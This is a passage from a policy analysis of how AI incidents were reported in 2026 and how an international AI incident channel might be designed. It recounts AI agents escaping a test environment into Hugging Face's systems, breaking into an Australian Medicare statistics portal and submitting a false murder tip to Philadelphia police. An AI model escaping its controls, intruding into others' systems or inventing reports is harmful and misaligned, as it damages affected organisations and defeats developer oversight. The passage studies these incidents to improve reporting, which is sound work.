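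Li and Li (2019), in *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, argue that regular communication between emergencies builds the confidence to share information during one. They work for the WHO office that runs Exercise Crystal, so they are not neutral, but the argument is plausible for governments that are willing to share and only lack practice. For unwilling governments, organisers could at least include some of the consequences of reporting in the exercise. They could invent an accident that is clearly the reporting country's own fault, have another team threaten to close its border, and require the official who grants clearance in real life to play that part. Some governments would refuse to join such an exercise, and that would be useful to know.

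## How warnings of AI incidents travelled in 2026

Reporting a real accident carries risks that reporting an invented outbreak in a drill does not. In 2026 two American AI companies had real accidents to report, and between them they faced angry governments, a lawsuit and talk of criminal charges. Most of the accidents involved agents, which are AI programs that carry out a task over many steps on their own, for example by searching and using websites. Enough dates are known in three cases to trace who told whom, and when.

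### Three incidents

The first of these incidents to become public involved OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In mid-July, during a test of hacking ability, several of its models got out of the closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, whose website researchers use to share AI models. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing people familiar with the investigation, reports that OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the intrusion and the FBI had heard of it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* puts the lag at roughly a week. Hugging Face presumably knew before OpenAI did. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore.

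On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face case for Australian businesses and public bodies. Its staff did not know that another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government server five weeks earlier.

OpenAI had asked that agent to research spending on medicines in an internal test. In the early morning of 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one health institute and turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It got past the portal's protections and retrieved public and non-public files, which contained totals, not patients' records. The dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to set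 out the events day by day.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, at 2.42 a.m. in Australia, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses to collect security tips from the public. Staff found the email 35 and a half hours later during a daily inbox check. They began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Signals Directorate heard the same day, according to 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*, an Albanian report. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24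 September.

The third case involved Anthropic, which was having its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and claimed to have seen someone matching a description. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective received it. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* adds that the company shut down the testing process and met police officials the day after notifying them. Anthropic published a report on 9 October.

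| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June | mid-July | 18 July |
| Developer finds out | by 12 August | about a week later | 28 September |
| First notice to those affected | 10 September | probably knew before OpenAI | 7 October |
| Public announcement | 24 September | 21 July | 9 October |
| Days before the developer knew | up to 54 | about 7 | 72 |
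| Days from knowing to telling | at least 29 | – | 9 |

### Where the time went

Most of the delay came before anyone at the company had noticed the incident. That stage took up to 54 of the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email, and 72 of the 81 days in Philadelphia. Most of the delay in reporting SARS also came early, before the province told Beijing. But provincial officials knew of the outbreak for part of that time, whereas the AI companies had records of their agents' actions that nobody had read.

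The pattern also fits three cases in which Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organisations during security tests. According to PBS, Anthropic said it had contacted the organisations but did not name them. Members of Congress complained in a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, that the earliest case dated from April and went undetected for about three months. They also noted that Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, warnings about AI incidents are useful to other developers as well as to victims. The disclosure may also have prompted the review in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach.

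Most of the victims noticed nothing. The false tip was in the Philadelphia police's records for 11 weeks, but it looked like any other spam. The Australian inquiry was due to examine why the country's security agencies had missed the breach, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. In 1986, Sweden had instruments that could measure fallout from anywhere, but an intrusion leaves traces only on the computers involved, so a government has to be examining the right one to detect it.

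Some of the delay may have come from people not recognising an event as something to report. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden filling in forms, so a reviewer checking for broken instructions could have passed over the false tip. OpenAI's email to Services Australia had a related problem, because it presented the breach as a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified. This was true, and the email also said that the model had read internal files and created a small test file on the server. But it read like the tips that the inbox existed to receive, and staff handled it as one.

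The email also went to the wrong address, and OpenAI probably knew of a better one. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's copy of a news story. The story does not say whether Altman knew of the breach at the time. The company had access to senior politicians, but the people writing security notices evidently did not use it. Altman later admitted "problems with protocols", according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's.

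Internal review took at least 29 days at OpenAI and nine at Anthropic. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Companies do need to check, since a false report would alarm a government for nothing. But OpenAI did not need a month to say that one of its agents had got into a particular server, and its email offered to provide supporting evidence later anyway. A short alert in August, like one a duty officer might send about a reactor, would have let Services Australia fix the weakness while OpenAI investigated. Attackers now take about ten hours to exploit a newly detected weakness, according to Tony Burke, the home affairs minister. The risk here was smaller because apparently only OpenAI knew about the weakness, but nobody could be sure of that.

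In another case, described by Nolan (2026) in Fortune, a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks, but OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. The number of people who knew probably made the secret harder to keep, as the notification model would predict.

Australia then added further delays. The ANAO, the national audit office, had examined how Services Australia managed cyber incidents in 2024, and the agency had agreed to ten recommendations. Yet its staff still checked the inbox only once a day, and the news took more than a week to reach the officials who coordinate a national response. Katy Gallagher, the minister in charge of the agency, said the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave a technical briefing on 22 September. The agency closed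 the portal and moved its data to more secure systems.

Believing the warning was the easiest of the five steps. A company gains nothing by falsely confessing to breaking into a government's computers, so the admission was credible for the same reason as Schelling's note about an explosion at the sender's own base. The Australians could also test the weakness themselves. They had more reason to doubt the company's assurance that the agent had seen no personal information, and the Signals Directorate supported a separate forensic investigation.

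Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the manner of the notice was unacceptable. The Philadelphia police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Both complaints combine slow detection with slow reporting, which have different remedies. A reporting deadline would have shortened the nine days Anthropic took to report, but not the 72 days before that. Anthropic said that its incidents had minimal effect in the real world. That is fair for a tip that nobody read, but the spam filter, not the company, kept it from detectives.

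### What the law requires

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had broken a clear duty to notify the people it had affected. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, both companies told Australia's parliament in October that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such breaches, and that they would welcome a law requiring it. They may be sincere, because a company that reports a breach while its rivals stay quiet looks more dangerous than those rivals, and a duty on all of them would reduce that disadvantage.

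The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require developers of the most powerful AI models to report some incidents. The AI Act has a voluntary code of practice that gives signatories a recognised way to show that they comply, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline for first report | Recipient | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
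| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | The same, with a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | The same | Voluntary, since 2025 |
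| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as California's, after amendments in 2026 | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |

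California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. None of these three cases came close to that threshold. Under the European code, a developer must also send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Like the nuclear convention, the code lets the sender begin by reporting the information it already has.

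The AI Act has another reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. That duty would not have covered a research agent, and European legislators have postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

### The Medicare breach under each law

If all four rules had been in force in August and had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York by 15 August, the European AI Office by 17 August and California by 27 August. These deadlines are counted from 12 August, the latest date on which OpenAI can have learned of the breach. Services Australia heard of it on 10 September. Even a report made on the New York deadline would have come 57 days after the breach, because all the rules count from when the developer finds out.

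The rules probably did not cover the breach, though. It killed or injured nobody, so it did not meet California's first triggers. The agent evaded an Australian server's protections but is not known to have deceived OpenAI, so the breach did not meet the deception trigger either. New York's version probably would not have covered it either.

The European position is less certain. The breach did not irreversibly disrupt anything, and the files held no personal data. It could count under the code as a cyberattack involving OpenAI's model, but somebody would have to decide that reading a statistics server's files was "serious". OpenAI could also argue that the Act did not apply, because it exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and the agent was an internal one without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The Commission could answer that the Act's duties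 apply throughout a model's development. The false tip in Philadelphia would fall outside all four rules.

The Hugging Face intrusion comes closer to meeting the reporting triggers, since the models escaped controls that OpenAI had set. But California's trigger requires escape, deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it excludes behaviour that a test is designed to elicit. A five-day European deadline would have made little difference, because OpenAI disclosed the intrusion publicly soon after noticing it.

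None of these triggers covers an agent that enters another country's computers and does little damage. High thresholds are useful because broad triggers produce many false alarms, as the trials of the health rules showed, and a state office that received a report about every unwanted form submission would soon stop reading them. But a government will want to know that a foreign company's agent has entered its server even if the files turn out to be unimportant, partly because it cannot tell whether they are until it looks.

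Australia now plans its own reporting duty. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, whose findings remain secret. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the main recommendations. The review advised the government to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would include misaligned behaviour (when a model acts against its developer's intentions) and cyber incidents caused by agents. It also advised looking at ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as protecting companies that disclose them. Ministers have promised a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and aim to bring a bill to parliament in 2027. They have not settled the reporting deadline. Under a 72-hour deadline like New York's, Australia would have heard about the breach 26 days sooner.

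The review also asks for options for a new crime, committed when a company's model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. This could undermine the reporting duty. In the notification model, doubling what a company loses when an accident becomes known, from 10 to 20, raises the chance of discovery needed to make reporting worthwhile from 0.53 to 0.72. Protection for companies that come forward would lower that threshold again, so the two recommendations need to go together. Australian law already prohibits computer intrusion, but HeadTopics reports that the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. By then, the government had been discussing the breach publicly for weeks.

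### The company, its government and the government affected

The nuclear convention relies on the state where an accident happens to find out and then tell its neighbours. The news did not start with a government in any of the three AI cases. It started with the developer in two and probably with another company in the third. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls this an "expertise-authority gap" in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Companies, universities and safety specialists hold most of the knowledge, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis.

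Laws that require companies to report to their own governments only partly close this gap. If the Medicare breach had met California's reporting criteria, the report would have gone to a state emergency office. The law lets state officials pass such reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but it does not list foreign governments. Australia would therefore have depended on California telling the US federal government and the federal government telling Australia, and neither was required to. The European Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that protects it, but it is not required to either.

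The US government has relied on goodwill. In September President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a self-policing agreement that the president called "morally binding". *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving American federal, state or local agencies, and notified each agency. An affected American city and its national government were therefore both told. In the Australian case, the only known warning went directly from the company to the agency.

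That direct route has an advantage over the nuclear one, because an AI developer's records normally show which websites an agent visited, so the developer can work out whom to warn without asking any government. The Soviet government could not have listed every country that Chernobyl's cloud would reach. The developer may still not know which office in a foreign country is open, has authority and has staff who will understand the message. Governments could easily fix that by publishing a contact point. Albanese has promised national standards by the end of 2026 that will set out how companies should notify the government.

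Direct notice would be much harder between rivals. If the agent had got into a health ministry's server in China, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to email the Chinese government, which might have treated the message as a confession of espionage. OpenAI's lawyers would probably have wanted Washington's approval first. Xiao warns that when trust is low, a government may mistake an unintended cyber action by an AI system for a deliberate attack. An explanation from the American government over the planned US–China channel might carry more weight than an email from a company. But Washington could not have explained the breach before OpenAI found it in August, and even then none of the laws above would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Washington.

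## Designs for an AI incident channel, and which lessons carry over

So far the channel between Washington and Beijing consists of one sentence, which each government published in its own version. The White House released the American version on 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi's state visit, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet mostly about trade. According to the text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's name for AI.

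China's State Council published an almost identical sentence the next day, with "AI" where the Americans had written "SI", although the White House had said that the two leaders agreed to use the new term. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sentences. The difference hardly matters in a press release, but an operator filling in an incident form will need a single term for what has gone wrong.

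The agreement followed Trump's visit to Beijing in May, when he and Xi decided that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The weekend before the September summit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a notification system to He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, as VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had spent little time on AI, and most of that on the name. He also told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and that "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

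On 10 November, Bessent said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Bessent also said that when the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that a human should be involved in launching any major military operation (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's vaguer version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

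The public record lacks nearly everything an operator would need. In September neither Washington nor Beijing had said what counts as an AI incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. By mid-November they had still not said who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They have published no reply times, message format or rule about what companies must tell them. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for an AI hotline between Western countries and China. Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report on her speech, adds that Washington and Beijing had not announced whether theirs was working.

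That is not yet slow compared with the Moscow–Washington line, which opened 71 days after the two governments signed the memorandum in 1963. 5 December was also 71 days after the White House announcement. But the 1963 negotiators had already settled the equipment, cable route and languages when they signed.

### What the designers propose

Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, offer the most developed outline. They want a channel for notification only. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes gradual problems, such as a model whose performance slowly declines. Other channels would handle clearly hostile acts by a state. Operators would exchange technical facts without arguing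 about blame or trading intelligence.

Karson and Koh suggest three tiers of use: sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. The tiers are based on a distinction made by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The State Department could host the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with the leading developers. China's foreign ministry could pair with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates AI and assesses models before release. Karson and Koh think the CAC is close enough to the top leadership, and technical enough, to get a warning to the right engineers without first sending it up the political chain.

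American officials may fear that Beijing will demand concessions for taking part. Karson and Koh argue that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both are about equally worried, and they see signs of equal worry. China's 2025 emergency plan puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Washington strengthened its oversight after Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. But equal worry may not last, because an American president who thinks the US is a year or more ahead could decide that China needs the channel more.

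Their institute has also proposed a standing forum. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose that officials use it to agree on definitions, share information routinely, write the notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The forum is modelled on the two militaries' maritime agreement, which they cite as evidence that the rivals can sustain narrow, regular talks. But China suspended those talks for a long time, which suggests that the agreement is a better precedent for reviewing incidents calmly afterwards than for talking during them.

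In a 2024 article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, Ruhl proposes a simpler arrangement in which Washington and Beijing would either set up a hotline for AI incidents or explicitly agree to use their existing ones. The Chatham House paper by Wilkinson and colleagues points towards a wider arrangement, built on existing institutions and monitoring. Metreweli's speech was similarly broad. It gave the example of a technical fault that interrupts essential services in several countries and is mistaken for a deliberate act. A hotline would let governments warn each other, check facts and discuss their responses while the cause was still unclear.

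### Where they disagree

Karson and Koh want the channel to begin with two members, the United States and China, because they lead in AI and every extra government adds costs and its own political agenda. Others could join later. The incidents of 2026 are a good argument for including more governments. OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian server, and a line between Washington and Beijing would not have carried the necessary warning. But large networks tend to include many members who don't answer, as tests of the United Nations' cyber directory showed. Many governments can share a contact list and a message form while two of them hold private talks, and the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center already serves many governments from one office.

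The clear advantage of a civilian host is that Beijing tends to cut military contacts first. But if a power grid fails, military officers will help decide whether it was an attack. A foreign ministry that hosts the AI channel could repeat Russia's 1995 failure over the Norwegian rocket, so it needs a tested way to reach the military within minutes. Godek and Elmgren would include both civilian and military subgroups, and adapt the defence telephone link for physical accidents involving military AI. In September the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Someone will have to decide which channel handles an incident in which a drone crosses a border because its software failed.

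A civilian host doesn't protect a channel from politics either. American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, with the White House's National Security Council and the State Department leading for Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the arrangement did not continue after the change of president. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says Chinese officials seemed to treat those talks as one pillar of the whole relationship, like earlier talks on climate, whereas the Americans treated them as specialised risk management. If Beijing sees the AI channel in the same way, it may well suspend it as it did the climate talks. A small office with permanent staff and its own budget is harder to suspend than a series of visits by senior officials.

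Designers also have to decide how much to make compulsory. Karson and Koh would impose no enforceable commitments. A critic could object that voluntary rules let China's defence minister refuse Austin's call in 2023 without breaking them, but the nuclear record offers little evidence that compulsory rules work better, since states seem never to have used the compulsory article. A promise to acknowledge every message within an hour still seems worth asking for, because it is a small duty that would not oblige anyone to admit anything, and a breach would be obvious.

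Compulsory reporting matters more within countries than between them, because governments can warn each other only of what companies tell them. Karson and Koh accept that poor domestic information could cause confusion, but would start work on the channel anyway because negotiations take time and AI is advancing quickly. They are probably right to start before domestic reporting is fixed, provided that nobody treats the channel alone as a complete system.

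Ruhl poses a choice between a new line and the existing presidential and defence links. Staff on the existing links lack technical training, the governments have no agreed procedures for AI, and both links have a record of unanswered calls. A new line would start without that record, but the same leaders would decide whether anyone answered. An agreement to use the existing links could take effect the day both sides signed it, so it would be a reasonable stopgap. Either way, the staff need something to send each other on ordinary days. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking first.

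### A test for what to report

Specialists who spoke to VOA disagreed about what would trigger a notification. Triolo, the China and technology specialist, expects governments to notify each other when an autonomous agent gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one into the Medicare portal would meet Triolo's trigger but not Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems.

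Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a fuller test of whether an incident needs an international response. An official would go through eight questions in order:

1. Did an AI system help to cause the event, and how sure are we? If it did not, the official discards the case.
2. Does an existing legal exemption, such as one for military uses, exclude it? The test adds no exemptions of its own.
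3. Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's hands, or did the developer lose control? Any of these means immediate escalation, without proof of harm.
4. Does the event share a cause with other recent ones? If so, the official assesses them together.
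5. What kind of harm has it done, and does that harm reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require several countries to act together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others? The official asks whether anyone can contain the event, regain control, restore the systems and repair the effects on society.
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems or countries share?

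The test labels severe harm that spreads across borders "escalate", meaning governments should coordinate their response. It labels a near miss, or a milder event that matters abroad, "alert", which means sharing information or offering help. Gomez and colleagues tried the test on ten documented cases.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Espionage by a Chinese-linked group using Anthropic's Claude; sexualised fake images that thousands of users made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; a Russian-linked network that planted disinformation in AI training data |
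| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed AI role; reported military targeting with AI; OpenAI's alleged failure to tell the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The test worked best on sudden, severe events in which the AI's part was easy to identify. It was harder to apply to harm that accumulates. Grok's users made about 6,700 fake images an hour at the peak, and no single image would have counted as severe. The fourth question partly solved this by letting the assessors judge the images as a group. Even then, when the team applied the scale's written descriptions, neither the images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category. Each scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for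 adding them up. So those two results must have depended partly on the assessors' own judgement of severity, and two governments could easily judge differently.

The trial also does not show whether officials would give consistent answers. Haustein and colleagues could measure consistency for the health rules because they surveyed national offices. Gomez and colleagues tested their own design and concede that other assessors might decide some points differently.

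All five escalated cases would probably fall outside the narrow channel that Karson and Koh want. Three were operations that investigators attributed to states or state-linked groups, and the other two built up gradually with no discrete event. Gomez and colleagues were asking when the world should coordinate, a broader question than when Washington should call Beijing. Slow harms are probably better suited to Godek and Elmgren's regular meetings. Officials there could use another of Gomez and colleagues' suggestions and watch for an abnormal rise in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud.

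A more serious difference is the treatment of intent. Gomez and colleagues leave it out because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours, and because WHO's rules apply to an outbreak whether natural or deliberate. Karson and Koh exclude clearly adversarial incidents, but a government may not know at first whether an incident is adversarial. A usable trigger would depend on what has happened and whose computers are affected, and motive could be established later.

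How the channel would treat the Medicare breach depends on its definitions. If an agent that gets past a foreign server's protections counts as a loss of developer control, OpenAI's case goes straight to escalation at the third question. If not, it should still produce an alert because it crossed a border. Either way, Australia would have received a notice that the laws in force probably did not require. Numerical thresholds could reduce arguments over words like "serious". European financial rules, for example, use figures such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption longer than 24 hours. However, a trigger based only on such figures would miss an intrusion that did little damage.

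### What carries over from reactors, outbreaks and banks

A duty officer who answers at any hour is as useful for AI incidents as for reactor accidents, but will know only what companies disclose. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers can see a dangerous event in their records but often cannot see the harm, while the authorities who can see the harm don't know the cause. Each government therefore needs a second set of contact points inside the large developers, staffed by people who can search the records and stop an AI agent. Companies should have to report at a lower threshold than governments do, so that officials can choose which incidents to pass on. The swap lines suggest that Washington and Beijing should each deal with their own companies and vouch for the information they pass on.

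Independent detection carries over badly to AI incidents, as the Medicare breach showed. In the notification model set out earlier, with a reporting cost of 10 and a penalty of 5, a sender with a 50% chance of being discovered does better to report if the help it gets is worth more than 2.5. If the chance is 10%, the help has to be worth more than 8.5. Designers who can't raise the chance of discovery must therefore offer much more in return. They could promise that the victim will share its logs, which the developer needs to find out what its agent did, and that prosecutors will be more lenient with a company that reports within days.

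For AI incidents, the best replacement for radiation monitors may be a right like WHO's to ask a government about a rumour. A victim could use the channel to send the time and the network addresses and ask whether the other side recognises them. Most proposals concentrate on the country where the fault began, but the country that suffers the damage will sometimes know first, and it has no reason to hide what happened from the other.

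A warning about an AI accident is also harder to believe than one about a leaking reactor, because a hacking agent behaves like a hacker. A bare denial is unconvincing, since an attacker could easily send one too. A sender can do better by handing over something that an attacker would want to keep, such as the addresses the agent is working from, the accounts it has taken over and a way to shut it out. To use invented figures, suppose Beijing thinks there is an even chance that an outage was deliberate, that an innocent sender would provide working details eight times in ten, and that an attacker would do so once in ten. After receiving working details, Beijing should put the chance of an attack at about 11 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.45). An attacker who had already got what it wanted might be happy to hand the details over, so the message is more convincing while the disruption is still useful to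 an attacker.

The nuclear convention's list of what a notification should contain mostly carries over to AI incidents, except for the cause, which could reveal secrets. Explaining how an agent got into a network may expose an unfixed software flaw that a rival could use against the sender's own hospitals. Explaining how it escaped its developer's controls may show what the newest model can do. A first message could leave the cause blank and describe only the effects and how to stop them. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, and Trump's remarks suggest that American officials would rather say too little. Experts could discuss causes later, in a review like the one naval officers hold once a year.

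Clearance is the part that most needs replacing. Even the fastest reply of June 1967 took 27 minutes, and an AI agent can do a lot in that time. Pre-agreed formats like those of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would help, but two further steps would save more time. A developer could commit to halting any agent that enters a foreign system without permission, even before anyone decides whether to tell the other government. Monitoring software could also alert both technical offices at once, although false alarms would be frequent at first.

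Governments should be much more cautious about automating the response. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 went no further because an officer doubted it. The oral understanding from Shenzhen could help if both armies observe it. Waiting for a person slows the response, which gives a warning time to arrive.

### A hospital at two in the morning

Chan's hospital example is a good test of all this. Suppose an American company's AI agent, while working on a research task, gets into the network of a hospital in Chengdu and changes its access settings. At 2 a.m. on Saturday, which is 1 p.m. on Friday in Washington, nurses lose access to patient records and the blood-ordering system.

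The company's records show what happened, but nobody is reading them, and in two of the 2026 cases developers took weeks to notice. The hospital's engineers, however, can see within an hour that the traffic comes from an American data centre. Beijing therefore sends the first useful message, giving Washington the addresses and times and asking whether anyone recognises them. The American duty officer passes it to the developers. Searching billions of records for anything odd is slow, but looking for one address at one hour might take an afternoon. If the channel carried only admissions of responsibility, Beijing would have to wait for the company to discover the problem itself.

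*Receiving.* The answer reaches Beijing early on Saturday morning. It is written, so nobody has to agree to a conversation. An officer at the CAC acknowledges it without asking a superior, if the rules protect officers who do so. Otherwise the message may go unanswered until a senior official wakes up, as American messages have in the past.

*Understanding.* Addresses, account names and times need no translation, and the hospital's engineers can use them at once. But the message still has to get from a regulator in Beijing to a server room in Chengdu, perhaps through a health ministry and provincial authorities. OpenAI's email to Australia and the news of SARS were each delayed within a single country. China can rehearse this part of the route without American help.

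Chinese engineers block the addresses and find that the details are accurate. This is good evidence that the sender wants the disruption to end, but weaker evidence that the agent was there by accident. Some officials will suspect a deliberate operation that went wrong. The company's logs of the agent's original task would help, though lawyers in Washington will object to sending them.

When the company finds its own agent, it can stop it immediately, whereas a reactor operator could not stop a radioactive cloud. These invented times compare a message that waits for full clearance with a short alert in an agreed format.

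| Stage | Full clearance | Short alert first |
|---|---|---|
| Company finds its agent and stops it | 4 h | 4 h |
| Lawyers and officials approve a message | 11 h | 15 min |
| Operators send it and pass it on | 1 h | 15 min |
| Chinese engineers check it | 2 h | 2 h |
| Leaders decide how to respond | 1 h | 1 h |
| Total | 19 h | 7 h 30 min |

The agent stops after four hours in both cases, so the patients benefit only from a somewhat faster repair. The larger benefit is sparing Chinese leaders eleven and a half hours of deciding how to respond to an apparent American attack on a hospital. If a spokesperson publicly blames Washington in that time, a later explanation will be much harder to accept.

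The outcome could be worse with the countries reversed. Several Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can run a copy on their own machines. If an agent built on one of these disrupted a hospital in Ohio, the developer would have no records to search. The records would be with whoever was running the agent, possibly in a third country outside the channel. Beijing could truthfully answer that it did not know who was responsible, and Washington would have little reason to believe it. The developer's engineers could still explain how the model behaves and how to interrupt it.
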